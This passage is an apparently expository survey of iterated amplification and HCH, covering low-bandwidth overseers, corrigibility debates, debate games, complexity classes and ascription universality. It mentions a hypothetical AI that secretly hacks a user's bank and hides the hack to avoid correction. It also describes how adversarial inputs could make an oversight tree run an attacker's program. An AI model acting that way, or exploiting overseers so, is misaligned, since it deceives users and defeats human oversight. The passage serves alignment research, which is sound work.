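The last row looks too generous because it allows only about 2.6 bits per word. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, or five to six bits per word, which would give about 5 and 18 words. Either way, a low-bandwidth copy sees a phrase or perhaps a sentence at a time. Hugh reads about 3,750 words, or some 20,000 bits, in 15 minutes at 250 words a minute.

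### A sentence that nobody reads whole

Dai suggested translation as a task that the restriction makes harder. A person who has learned French from many examples has a good model of how French sentences correspond to English ones, but may be able to use it only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. The knowledge isn't a list of rules that the person could give to others.

The French sentence "Elle m'a posé un lapin" means "She stood me up", but a copy who sees only the last word will correctly translate it as "rabbit". A copy who knows French and sees the whole sentence will recognise the idiom. If each copy sees only one word, somebody has to think of asking whether the words form an idiom. That's feasible with five words, but much harder with a joke that depends on a remark two pages earlier.

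Christiano accepted that the quality of translation would fall, and proposed to go on breaking tasks down anyway. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and might only be able to recommend consulting a dictionary. He described the proposal as replacing the original human with "an impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

He also sketched how such a tree could recover some of the ability. One copy loops over the ways of splitting the sentence in two and asks other copies for the most plausible meanings of each part. For every pair of meanings, it asks what the combination could mean and how plausible that is. Copies further down the tree check whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, or search a large database for other sentences with the same construction. Dai tested the idea with a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children,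 some of whom couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time. Christiano's outline produced the more obvious reading, and he acknowledged that the tree would have to go a lot deeper to find the other one.

Dai pointed out that this method uses a different skill from the one it replaces. The person running this tree has to know a lot of linguistics, which a fluent speaker doesn't need. If linguists in general are wrong about some concept, every copy will be wrong about it too. So narrowing the view changes who makes a good overseer, and a gifted translator may be less useful than a mediocre one who can explain how sentences work.

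### Losing the sense of being helpful

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argued that copies that see only a small piece of a task could lose much more than the ability to translate. To split a request into smaller tasks, Hugh also has to understand what it means and keep the user's interests in mind. His skill at both may be as hard to put into words as a translator's, and he may only be able to use it when he sees a whole request in context.

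On Dai's account, a copy who sees only fragments will tend to take language too literally. Ordinary language is full of sentences with more than one meaning, and it often takes a good grasp of the language to notice the ambiguity, so the copy won't realise that anything has gone wrong. Corrigibility is also at risk. Dai said that when he tries to be helpful, he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows, uses it to interpret the request, and then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. He couldn't say exactly how he does most of that, so he couldn't write it down for copies to do in pieces.

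Christiano's general answer to lost knowledge is to recover it from outside the tree. No one in the tree has to speak French if the tree has a good policy for using the information in its environment, including human experts. What the tree learns can then be distilled into the trained model. Christiano wrote that this doesn't remove the trade-off between the benefits and risks of using outside information, but may separate that trade-off from the problem of training the agent. This approach also assumes that the impoverished overseer is still universal, which is the subject of the next section.

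Dai had two objections to applying this answer to corrigibility. First, if the low-level copies do little beyond literal-minded work, it is unclear what they add over training a machine-learning system directly on the outside sources. Second, an outside expert is also human, so a system that learns from the expert in large chunks risks corrupting the expert and then learning the corrupted version, while one that learns in small chunks loses the same information as before. Dai concluded that corrigibility couldn't be learned safely, at least not in any way that was clear to him.

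Christiano called this a reasonable objection but not a decisive one, and part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "corrigibility". Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money and finding that it had secretly hacked into his bank because it didn't know this was against his morals. Christiano considered that a lack of competence. He said an incorrigible AI would do something like hide the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped for a core of simple responses that avoids this sort of behaviour from the start and gets better at modelling users and detecting ambiguity as amplification proceeds. Dai later added a note to the post saying that he had not used "corrigibility" quite as Christiano did.

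The narrower meaning requires less of the small-view copies, but it doesn't make them useful. Until the tree has learned to interpret people well, it can either refuse most requests or make mistakes that an ordinary human assistant would avoid. When Dai pressed this point, Christiano said he didn't think such a system would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant. He considered modelling the user just one of many factors in how dangerous an assistant is.

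### Classifying an image through claims about its parts

Recognising a cat in a photograph looks at least as hard to divide up as translation, since people do it at a glance and can't say how. Christiano tried dividing it up with a game suggested by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's work. Two debaters disagree about what an image shows and try to convince a judge who can't see it. One says that it's a cat because it has pointed ears. Asked to support that, the debater makes a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at an angle of 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at.

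After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images. The claims form a tree from "it's a cat" down to single pixels, and copies could follow it upwards from pixels to an answer.

Another player of the game noticed that the debaters mostly communicated by marking out regions of the image, such as the ears, the eyes or a dark area. With handwritten digits, they mainly established which areas were light and which were dark. This was useful only because the judge was already good at recognising a digit from such a description. A judge who had never seen a 7 would have learned very little from it. The judge sees only one original pixel but still relies on a lifetime's experience of looking at things, and it isn't obvious that a table of responses to separate small queries would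 hold the same knowledge.

OpenAI tested the same principle on handwritten digits, with a judge that sees only a few pixels. Two debaters who can see the complete image take turns revealing pixels. The full image represents information too large for a human, and each pixel represents one point in a discussion. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* refines this experiment. Its agents play perfectly against the judge and choose 4 of 36 cells for it to see, and training makes the judge nearly optimal at judging what they show. Both experiments rely on agents that see the whole image and can pick out the informative parts. No node in a low-bandwidth tree sees the whole image, so the copies would have to search for those parts.

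Dai raised a further limit. The game works for cats and dogs because people can say how they differ. People can also reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, but they rely on small differences in features that they can't describe from memory, so an honest debater would have no simpler claim to make.

### Whether a narrow view could compete

Hubinger thinks a low-bandwidth overseer is unlikely to be competitive, meaning it would produce a weaker AI than developers could train without the restriction. He would rather handle strange inputs with something like a filtered version of HCH. Dai asked whether Christiano agreed, and recalled that Christiano still put the odds between the two kinds of overseer at about 50-50.

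A huge tree needn't slow training down much, because training runs only a few nodes at a time and the trained model stands in for the rest. The main difficulty is that the model also has to learn the subquestions, and Christiano accepted that these mustn't be much harder to learn than the task itself. Dai doubted that this condition would hold. Machine-learning systems could already learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew, none had learned to translate by applying linguistics. He also gave the example of predicting some property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would presumably ask for a simulation, which could be much harder for a model to learn than the prediction.

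Christiano replied that the tree doesn't have to reason from the physics. If a competing system has found a pattern that predicts well, the tree can use such a pattern too, provided the copies can make a case for its safety. This may well keep the tree competitive, but its predictions then rely on the pattern instead of the overseer's knowledge of physics.

A high-bandwidth overseer can do everything a low-bandwidth one can, so if a high-bandwidth tree isn't capable enough, a low-bandwidth one won't be either. One reader of Saunders's account proposed first building a high-bandwidth tree, then having it either construct the set of simple responses for a low-bandwidth tree or act as the low-bandwidth overseer itself. The proposal was for the case where the low-bandwidth scheme is sound but ordinary people aren't smart enough to build it.

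Another reader asked how this solved the security problem, since the high-bandwidth tree could still fall to an attack. The reply was that the tree would see fewer inputs and run for less time. A tree of 10²⁰ nodes might be almost certain to run into an attack somewhere, while one of 10¹⁵ nodes might not and might still be large enough for the job. People might also be able to check a low-bandwidth overseer that they couldn't have designed. But a corrupted tree could hide an attack in its design, and the people checking the design would then read the attack. So the proposal needs a tree that is large enough for the job but small enough to avoid attacks, and nobody in the exchange could show that such a size exists.

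### What remains of a smart person

Suppose a mechanic replaces Hugh. As a high-bandwidth overseer, the mechanic reads the old car's whole service record and notices that a new gearbox seal in June, followed by two oil top-ups, probably means that the seal didn't fix the leak. Hugh would have missed this in the same record. As a low-bandwidth overseer, the mechanic sees "June, gearbox seal, 450" in one node and "August, oil" in another, and responds to each much as Hugh would. The mechanic's experience then helps only if the mechanic has already turned it into a question, such as whether a car with a new seal has needed oil since.

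Saunders saw this as a change in what the system learns from people. With a high-bandwidth overseer, an AI learns reasoning, common sense and ways of noticing things from humans. With a low-bandwidth one, humans first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from that explicit reasoning. Humans have to do this even for hard philosophical questions, such as how to make decisions under deep uncertainty. A capable high-bandwidth person might handle these questions well enough as they came up, given a good summary, but for a low-bandwidth tree someone has to break them down in advance.

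A smart person can still contribute a good deal before the system runs, as Alice's team does with Bob's manual. Saunders pointed out that the limit applies to what a copy can take in at runtime, and that nothing limits the preparation.

Dai asked why, in that case, anyone should use a person instead of programming the algorithm directly. Christiano gave two reasons. The algorithm might work but be too slow to use, and amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. A person responding to small inputs is also still far more expressive than anything programmers could write by hand. He considered the first reason more important, and it applies equally well to a table. He thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance it will use an explicit set of responses that researchers understand, rather than a messy one learned from humans.

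## Is there a minimum competence that suffices for every question?

A table of a hundred million responses is worth writing only if copies who follow it can together work out things that nobody on Alice's team knows. To do this, they need universality, which Cotra listed among the conditions for amplification. If people have it, there is a minimum competence that suffices for every question, and above that minimum, greater ability only reduces the size of the tree needed.

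Adding long numbers has a threshold of this kind. Suppose each copy sees one column of digits and the reply from the copy handling the column to its right. Someone who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length this way, using 30 copies for a 30-digit sum. Someone who can add three columns at once needs only ten copies. But someone who has never learned to carry will think that 27 + 15 is 32, and using more copies of that person won't correct the error.

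Nobody has found the equivalent of carrying for reasoning in general, so the case for a threshold there rests on analogies. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* argues that nearly all humans already have a fully general way of thinking. On this view, people fall short of superintelligence because their brains have limited computing power and they can't freely rewrite their own instincts. A tree of copies would provide more computing power, but Hugh still couldn't access his instincts, which was the problem with Dai's translator.

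A reader of *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* found it plausible that minds are like computers, which need very little before they can run any program and have no higher level to reach afterwards. A reply offered some indirect evidence, arguing that without a threshold we would expect animals' mental abilities to vary much more than they do. Even if there is a sharp threshold, the abilities underneath it could still grow smoothly.

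The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calls crossing such a threshold a jump to universality. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could only print mathematical tables. If it could have read its settings from punched cards, punched new cards and chosen which to read next, it would have become the Analytical Engine, which could in principle compute anything that a human calculator could. Deutsch adds that every such jump happens in a digital system, because errors accumulate in any other kind. A minimum competence for trees of people may therefore have to include catching mistakes. Deutsch's universality depends only on whether a machine can run every program, while Christiano's fuller definition compares how much two systems know. A system can easily meet Deutsch's standard and still fall far short of Christiano's.

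### Running any program

The computer half of the analogy does carry over to trees, since copies with pointers can imitate a Turing machine. Each copy has to see very little of the machine, which consists of a tape of symbols, a head that sits on one square, a current state, and a table of rules. The copies store the tape as two chains of messages, one running left from the head and one running right. Each message holds one symbol and a pointer to the rest of its chain. The head is where the two chains meet, so no copy has to record its position.

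This machine adds one to a binary number, here 1011, or eleven. It starts on the last digit in the state "carry". If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and steps left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Pointer numbering restarts in every node.

| Node | What it receives | What the copy does |
|---|---|---|
| A | State carry, symbol 1, left #1, right #2 | Writes 0 and steps left. Opens #1: "1, then #3". Asks B to continue from state carry, symbol 1, left #3, right "0, then #2" |
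| B | State carry, symbol 1, left #1, right #2 | Writes 0 and steps left. Opens #1: "0, then #3". Asks C to continue from state carry, symbol 0, left #3, right "0, then #2" |
| C | State carry, symbol 0, left #1, right #2 | Writes 1 and stops. Replies "#1, then 1, then #2" |

The reply unfolds to 1100, which is twelve in binary. Copies A and B receive views that look identical, and they do the same thing. Even if the number had a million digits, no copy would see more than these did, and none would need to know what a binary number is.

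Even a very simple system can be Turing complete, meaning it can run any program. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. The whole rule fits in a table with eight entries, one for each combination of the three values, and it is Turing complete.

### What the complexity classes measure

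Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares training schemes by the kinds of problems they could solve if training produced the best possible model. The method, which Irving and colleagues introduced for debate, treats the human as a program that can query the model during training. On its own, this program can solve any problem in P but nothing harder. P is the class of problems for which the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

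A scheme "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which a perfectly trained model always answers correctly. The human does not have to be able to check the answer. Irving and colleagues noted that debate reaches a smaller class if we count only answers a human could verify.

Hubinger's updated list appeared later the same month in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. These are some of its entries:

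| Scheme | Class it can at least reach | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the human | P | Problems that the modelled human can already solve |
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems that need a moderate amount of memory, with no limit on time |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Problems that need up to exponentially many steps |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose solutions someone could check in exponentially many steps |
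| Strong HCH | R | Every problem that some program always solves in a finite time |

The results for HCH differ because the copies keep track of the tape in different ways. In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each copy performs one step of the machine and writes the entire tape into its question to the next copy. The tape therefore has to stay short enough to write out, which limits this proof to PSPACE.

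In the improved proof, the copies don't write out the tape. A copy is asked either for the machine's state and the symbol under the head at step *i*, or for the symbol *j* squares away from the head at that step. To answer the first kind of question, the copy asks for the state, the symbol under the head, and the symbols on either side of it at step *i* − 1, then applies the machine's rule. To answer the second, it finds out which way the head moved and asks about the corresponding square one step earlier. The machine can run for exponentially many steps because even large step numbers are short to write. One trillion, for example, takes only 13 digits.

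Strong HCH uses pointers, as in the binary example, and needs neither trick. It can imitate any machine that is known to halt.

The improved proof keeps the questions short, but the tree can still be huge. For a machine that runs for just 100 steps, the tree would have more than 10³⁰ nodes if it included every question separately, because copies repeatedly ask about the same early steps. A model that remembered its answers would avoid this repetition, and Hubinger's proof assumes that training has already produced such a model.

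One reader of the first post objected to that assumption. The reader argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P in general, so nobody can build the perfectly trained models, and that safety arguments about those models therefore give no evidence about the ones people could build. Another reader thought it a mistake to take the classes literally, because they describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though puzzles of that type are very hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. Hubinger thought the proofs work something like analogies that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory.

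We can learn little about the base human from the complexity results. The model assumes a person who can do everything in P, but the strong HCH proof uses almost none of that ability. The person only has to copy out a question and follow a table, so a slow clerk and a brilliant scientist reach the same complexity class. They differ in whether they could come up with the program, which the proof takes as given. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats it as an open problem to determine when schemes for supervising stronger systems work and when they provably can't.

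### When the input is a program

Being able to run any program is also a security problem because, as an entrant in a competition for criticisms of Christiano's approach pointed out, a tree with this ability might run a program supplied by an attacker. Meta-execution allows trees to have this ability, but a particular tree may lack it. Computer systems often become Turing complete by accident, though, and the entrant suspected that any tree useful enough for general questions would too.

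Attackers of ordinary software already rely on this. In return-oriented programming, an attacker takes control of the order in which fragments of a program's existing code run, and combines them into a new program without adding any code.

A service record could do the same to Hugh's tree. Suppose one entry reads "Cost: see note #4, adjusted as in note #5", and note #5 leads to further notes with further adjustments. The copy that reads the entry asks what is in note #4. Another copy applies the adjustment, and others follow up the remaining notes. Each copy does what anyone would do with a confusing document, but together they run a program written by the garage, so the garage can choose the total.

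Christiano's argument for security amplification limits how complex a query each copy reads, but not what the copies compute together. A budget would stop the garage's program from running forever, but a short program can still do plenty of harm. The entrant, with help from Saunders, added that developers might have to accept this and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find. Giving each copy a narrow view could make this worse, because copies who see only fragments are less likely to notice what the whole tree is doing. Somebody would have to ask whether the record is a description of repairs or a set of orders, and a rule table for running programs doesn't include that question.

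### Knowing what another computation knows

A tree of copies could run a chess program step by step and reproduce all its moves without anyone in the tree being able to say that the program evaluates Black's king as exposed. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) defines "ascription universality", which requires this sort of understanding. Roughly, a question-answering system A is ascription universal if it is better informed than any sufficiently simpler computation C. Christiano chose the awkward name partly to leave "universality" free for a better definition.

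One can easily find out what A believes by asking it. If A says there are probably infinitely many twin primes, then that is its belief. Most computations can't answer such questions, so an observer has to ascribe beliefs to them. One way is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must think of the position. Another is to look at how the output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 for 97, and would have printed 0 if 97 had not been prime, then it "knows" that 97 is prime. Christiano wasn't sure that this counterfactual could be made precise.

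Different methods will ascribe different beliefs to the same program, and one reader objected that there is no way in general to deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Christiano's definition doesn't need a single correct answer, because A has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work of finding the answers itself. A program that always prints "yes" will print "yes" when given Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would be unreasonable to credit it with knowing the theorem.

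What "better informed" means is harder to say. It can't mean being more accurate about everything, because even a true fact can push an estimate the wrong way. If Hugh learns that the old car passed its inspection last week, he will think a breakdown less likely, and he will be further from the truth if the gearbox fails tomorrow. Christiano instead defines the comparison from the point of view of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for those of A, and 𝔼² for those ascribed to C. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², from the perspective of 𝔼, if

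𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. A bounded quantity is one that stays within fixed limits. Φ stands for information about what the two systems believe, and it is nice if it is simple to state and one could confirm it by looking at finitely many of their estimates to finite precision.

The left side is the observer's best estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is their best guess at A's estimate. The two are equal when the observer adopts A's estimate as their own, whatever else they learn about A and C.

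### A numerical case

Suppose the neighbour wants to know whether the gearbox will fail within a year, and has records of 100 similar cars:

| | Leaking oil | Not leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gearbox | 18 of 20 failed | 10 of 20 failed |
| Quiet gearbox | 10 of 20 failed | 2 of 40 failed |

Let X be 1 if the gearbox fails and 0 if it doesn't. Hugh's tree uses only the sound of the gearbox, and a simple program uses only the oil log. The neighbour's car is noisy but not leaking. The tree reports a 70% chance of failure, because 28 of the 40 noisy cars failed, and the program reports 20%, because 12 of the 60 cars without a leak failed.

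The neighbour hears both figures and can work out what each system found. Of the 20 cars that were noisy but not leaking, 10 failed, so the neighbour's estimate is 50%. The left side of the equation is 0.5 and the right side is 0.7, so the tree doesn't dominate the program, even though everything the tree found was correct.

Now suppose Hugh thinks to ask about oil. The tree reports 50% for this car, the program still reports 20%, and the neighbour settles on 50%. The equation also holds for the other three kinds of car, because the tree now uses everything the program does. It still holds if the neighbour hears only that the tree's figure is above 40%. The figure is above 40% for 60 of the cars. Of these, 38 failed, and the tree's estimates for them average 38/60.

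Christiano's full definition also uses a family of systems, A[C], with one member for each computation C, because some computation will always know things that a fixed A doesn't. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and might be a debate with one more round than C could handle. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C itself as a hint. For example, if C is the training of a neural network, the debaters could share the network's internal values during training. The family is ascription universal, from the perspective of 𝔼 and in a given language, if, for every computation C, the beliefs that A[C] states dominate those that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

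Requiring A[C] to know what C knows is much stronger than requiring it to be able to run C. Suppose C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels photographs accurately, then uses that program on a new photograph. The program's success gives an observer reason to trust what it has detected in the picture, such as the curve of a dog's back. A[C] therefore has to know about the curve too, not only the correct label. Hubinger pointed out that if somebody stores the results of a malicious search in a lookup table, the table has no beliefs of its own to uncover. A[C] therefore has to keep up with whatever process produced the table, which Christiano agreed is the hard part.

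### How a tree might manage it

Christiano sketched how HCH could dominate several kinds of computation. The easiest case is a program that reasons by explicit deduction. For example, it might have found from past poker games that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is bluffing. Copies can follow the same deduction and test the rule against the same games. Suppose the rule should hold 80% of the time, and it held in 16 of 20 past hands. That record is about 47 times as likely if the rule is right as it would be if the twitching meant nothing. The copies can then trust the rule and whatever follows from it.

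A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case, because it may accurately predict what Alice will do next without containing anything labelled "Alice". The copies have to search for a bridging hypothesis, a way of translating facts about atoms into facts about people, that fits what they already know about both.

Christiano's strangest example forecasts the stock market by filling in a grid of numbers. The numbers obey certain constraints and maximise a certain quantity, and the number in one corner is the forecast. Each row stands for some uncertain fact about the world, but the rows are not labelled. A good guess at what the rows mean would explain both why the numbers obey the constraints and why the forecasts come true. A careful reasoner should prefer it to an account that explains the two separately.

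Finally, a program might design a new method of reasoning and start using it before the method has a track record. Christiano argued that if the tree already understands everything the designer knew, it also understands why the designer expected the method to work.

All of this assumes that HCH can behave like a good Bayesian, weighing every hypothesis by how well it explains the evidence. Christiano called the discussion extremely informal, and it doesn't show that any particular person's tree would reason this way. Some copy still has to propose the twitching rule or the meaning of a row. Trying every possibility would eventually find it, and Christiano hoped that this search wouldn't be much harder than the one that found the program. He was tentatively optimistic about programs that design other programs, and much more worried about opaque ones that just work.

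### Whose trust counts

The 𝔼 in the equation is an observer's expectation, so whether the tree passes the test depends on who the observer is. Suppose the neighbour also knows that the car once towed a caravan over the Alps, and so puts the chance of failure at 80%. The tree has no information about the trip and outputs 50%. The neighbour hears this and still thinks 80%, so the two sides of the equation are 0.8 and 0.5, and the tree fails. The same tree passes if the observer is a mechanic who hasn't heard about the caravan.

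To be universal from someone's perspective, a system has to know every fact that person knows. In Christiano's example, a debate that Paul judges may be universal from Paul's perspective, but one that Alice judges can't be unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he does. Even when two systems give identical answers, an observer may trust the one that worked its answer out and distrust the one that had the answer written into it as a wild guess.

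One reader suggested comparing the observer's estimate before and after hearing about C, so that a fact known only to the observer would cancel out. Christiano replied with a counterexample, adapted here to cars. The neighbour has secretly decided which of two cars to buy. The tree and the program both have the repair cost of each car, 400 for one and 1,000 for the other, but neither has information about the neighbour's choice. Asked for the chosen car's repair cost, the tree answers 700. If the neighbour then hears that the program's figure for that car is 1,000, the neighbour's estimate moves from 700 to 1,000. The program has changed the estimate even though it had no information that the tree lacked.

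Dependence on the observer is serious for trees of low-bandwidth overseers. Like Dai's translator, a restricted copy loses any knowledge that comes to mind only on seeing the whole input. Unless the tree gets that knowledge another way, it lacks things the unrestricted person knows, so it can't be universal from that person's perspective. This is true even if the restriction does no harm in practice.

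Yet Christiano wanted the restriction for security, and didn't think any of his idealised schemes would be universal without it. So the definition seems to need a restricted human for safety and an unrestricted one to pass the test.

Christiano proposed judging the tree from an impoverished perspective as well, one that lacks whatever knowledge the restricted copies lack. Someone must then show that this perspective is good enough, and he saw that this risks begging the question. A reader thought it natural not to trust a perspective weaker than one's own. Christiano replied that if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to produce good outcomes, then the AI is probably safe, even though a chemist might foresee a particular disaster. He also agreed that nobody should have to argue this way, and attributed the problem to a faulty definition. He hoped that a better one would define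 when a belief is justified without referring to an observer, though philosophers have long tried and failed to do this.

A system that passes gives the observer only limited assurance. If C plans to trick A[C], an observer who trusts A[C] won't expect the plan to succeed. For example, if C designs a computer with a working backdoor, the observer expects A[C] to know about it. C may still succeed through a lucky guess that A[C] had good reason to dismiss.

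### How much bigger the tree must be

A minimum competence is of little practical use if it requires an astronomically large tree, such as the one with more than 10³⁰ nodes. Christiano supposed that the overhead is only a small constant factor k, so that HCH with a budget of kn dominates any computation that HCH could carry out with a budget of n. He had in mind versions of HCH that get extra help, such as max-HCH or a tree with "advice". With advice, a perfect search finds the most informative hint of a limited length, and the tree uses it to answer the question.

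The assumption matters because supervisors are themselves supervised. If k is 10, supervising a computation of a million steps takes 10 million steps, and supervising that supervisor takes 100 million. If supervision instead took the square of the number of steps being supervised, these two layers would take 10¹² and 10²⁴ steps.

Christiano did not prove that the constant is small. One reader thought that reverse-engineering could take far more work, because the copies might have to untangle a convoluted algorithm and then develop new theory to explain why it works. The reader's test case was a theorem-prover with the intuition of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Christiano thought that even if HCH or debate is universal with perfect optimisation, the practical versions would need further ideas.

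The threshold idea also assumes that using a less able person requires only modestly more resources. Nobody has shown this, and it may be false for trees of people with an IQ of 90, another standard test case.

### A small core for reasoning

If a low-bandwidth overseer can be universal, a table of responses could replace it, and Christiano called such a table a core for reasoning. Rule 110's eight entries form a core for computation, but a core for reasoning would also need whatever lets the copies decide what to compute.

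Christiano noted that a core must exist if humans are universal at all, since it could consist of every question that a person could put into words in a lifetime. That core would be too large to use, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A useful core has to be small enough to write down or test, and Christiano thought that finding one would require a better understanding of intelligence than anyone had.

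He expected a core to capture the process people use to work on questions such as which theory of decision-making is correct, rather than the answers. He suggested this as the most promising use for the mathematical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the foundations of AI safety. Iterated amplification would then turn the core into a competitive AI, which would be easier to analyse and verify than one built from human habits.

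Christiano's 50% estimate for a core that researchers understand assumes that amplification works well, so it isn't the chance that such a core exists or that humans are universal. If the system instead learns a messy core from its human overseers, what it can do depends on who those overseers are.

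## Insight and expertise that more copies may not supply

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. *Prize for probable problems*, his announcement, listed obstacles that he thought might make the approach fail. One that directly concerns the base human is that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to break safely into pieces. Flashes of insight and professional expertise are the obvious candidates, since people who have them usually can't explain how they reach their conclusions.

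Some arguments of this kind point to a ceiling, meaning that a tree of copies of a given person would never reach some answers, however large the tree was. Others show only that the tree would need a huge amount of computation. A tree of 10³⁰ nodes is as useless today as an impossible one, but faster computers and better training can reduce the computation needed, while they don't change a ceiling.

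### One day to learn algebra

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a ceiling in a written exchange with Christiano the same year. He imagined copies of a smart person who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy works for only one day, long enough to get as far as understanding algebra. Yudkowsky asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

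This is a method for training neural networks that had already gone out of use. Training changes a network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors. It can go faster if one also knows the curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of curvatures (the Hessian) has 10¹² entries. The method never writes the table out. It finds the table's effect on one direction of change, v, from two slopes:

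Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε,

where H is the Hessian, θ the current parameters, g(θ) the slope at that point and ε a small number. With a single parameter x and an error of 3x², the slope is 12 at x = 2 and 12.06 at x = 2.01. The curvature is therefore 0.06 / 0.01, or 6.

A copy who knows only arithmetic can do that subtraction and division, but can't see why anyone would want the result. Yudkowsky chose the example because he knew of no simple metaphor that would let a person without calculus use this method in an engineering design, the way acceleration can explain a second derivative. Even if such a metaphor existed, a person without calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

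Passing on notes doesn't obviously help. One copy learns algebra by the evening and then stops, and the next starts again from arithmetic. That copy can read notes about calculus but won't understand them without first spending the day on algebra.

The copies could still gain the missing ability by acting as the parts of a Turing machine that runs a much smarter program, as the clerks in the previous section could. Yudkowsky compared such a copy to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine, and called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for producing Chinese replies. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the dish they like. In the same way, kind and honest copies can't make a program kind and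 honest if they don't understand it. Even if they were free to depart from the rules, they wouldn't know whether the program was optimising for good ends or bad ones, so a tree that gains its ability this way loses the reason for putting a person in it.

Christiano replied that his plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He had never assumed that a system with aligned parts must be aligned. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he didn't see this as a strong objection, because he thought humans, even if each has only a short time, will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He also thought trees could do things that looked to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, and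 proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then running the experiment.

This reply accepts that there is a ceiling but holds that it is high. Yudkowsky's example of a Go-playing network shows that the second claim depends on whether the original system would keep improving if it ran longer. Suppose a network's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, and someone trains a second network to reach in one step the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. Running the second network for 200 more steps, and copying the result again, will help only if the first would have kept improving. If the first would have stopped at some level, its successors stop there too, because they have no outside score to measure whether their moves are getting better or worse. AlphaGo, the program that Christiano used as a model for amplification, does have such a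 score, since the rules of Go determine who won.

Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos, who he thought could do nice things. But developers can't collect enough training examples if each takes a month of someone's time, so each copy lives for only a day. As he understood it, the realistic version of the scheme would also start with agents less intelligent than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

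That last remark is a guess, and so is Christiano's answer to it. The example of copies who know only arithmetic is better, though it assumes their ignorance. A base human who already knows calculus doesn't need to spend the day learning it. But for any base human, some subjects will take more than a day to learn. The tree can use such a subject only if the copies can split the understanding among them or trust a method that none of them understands. If they can do neither, adding copies won't help, but giving each copy more time or choosing a different base human might.

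### What Ramanujan saw in a minute

Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century, compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which seemed to come from nowhere. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu used him as a test for HCH. Zhu thought that reasoning spelled out in words could verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But he knew of no later mathematician who reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and so doubted that reasoning broken down into words could produce the results. If it can't, an HCH tree might know less than a theorem-proving program that reasons as Ramanujan did, and so fail the test of ascription universality.

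One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him.

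The steps are short once someone has found them. If the two totals are equal, then

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 to both sides gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, p² − 2q² = 1, with p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x. Any solution makes p/q very close to the square root of 2, which has the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting the fraction off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408, and every other one, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The first three solutions give streets of 1, 8 and 49 houses. The fourth has 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so the answer is house 204 on a street of 288.

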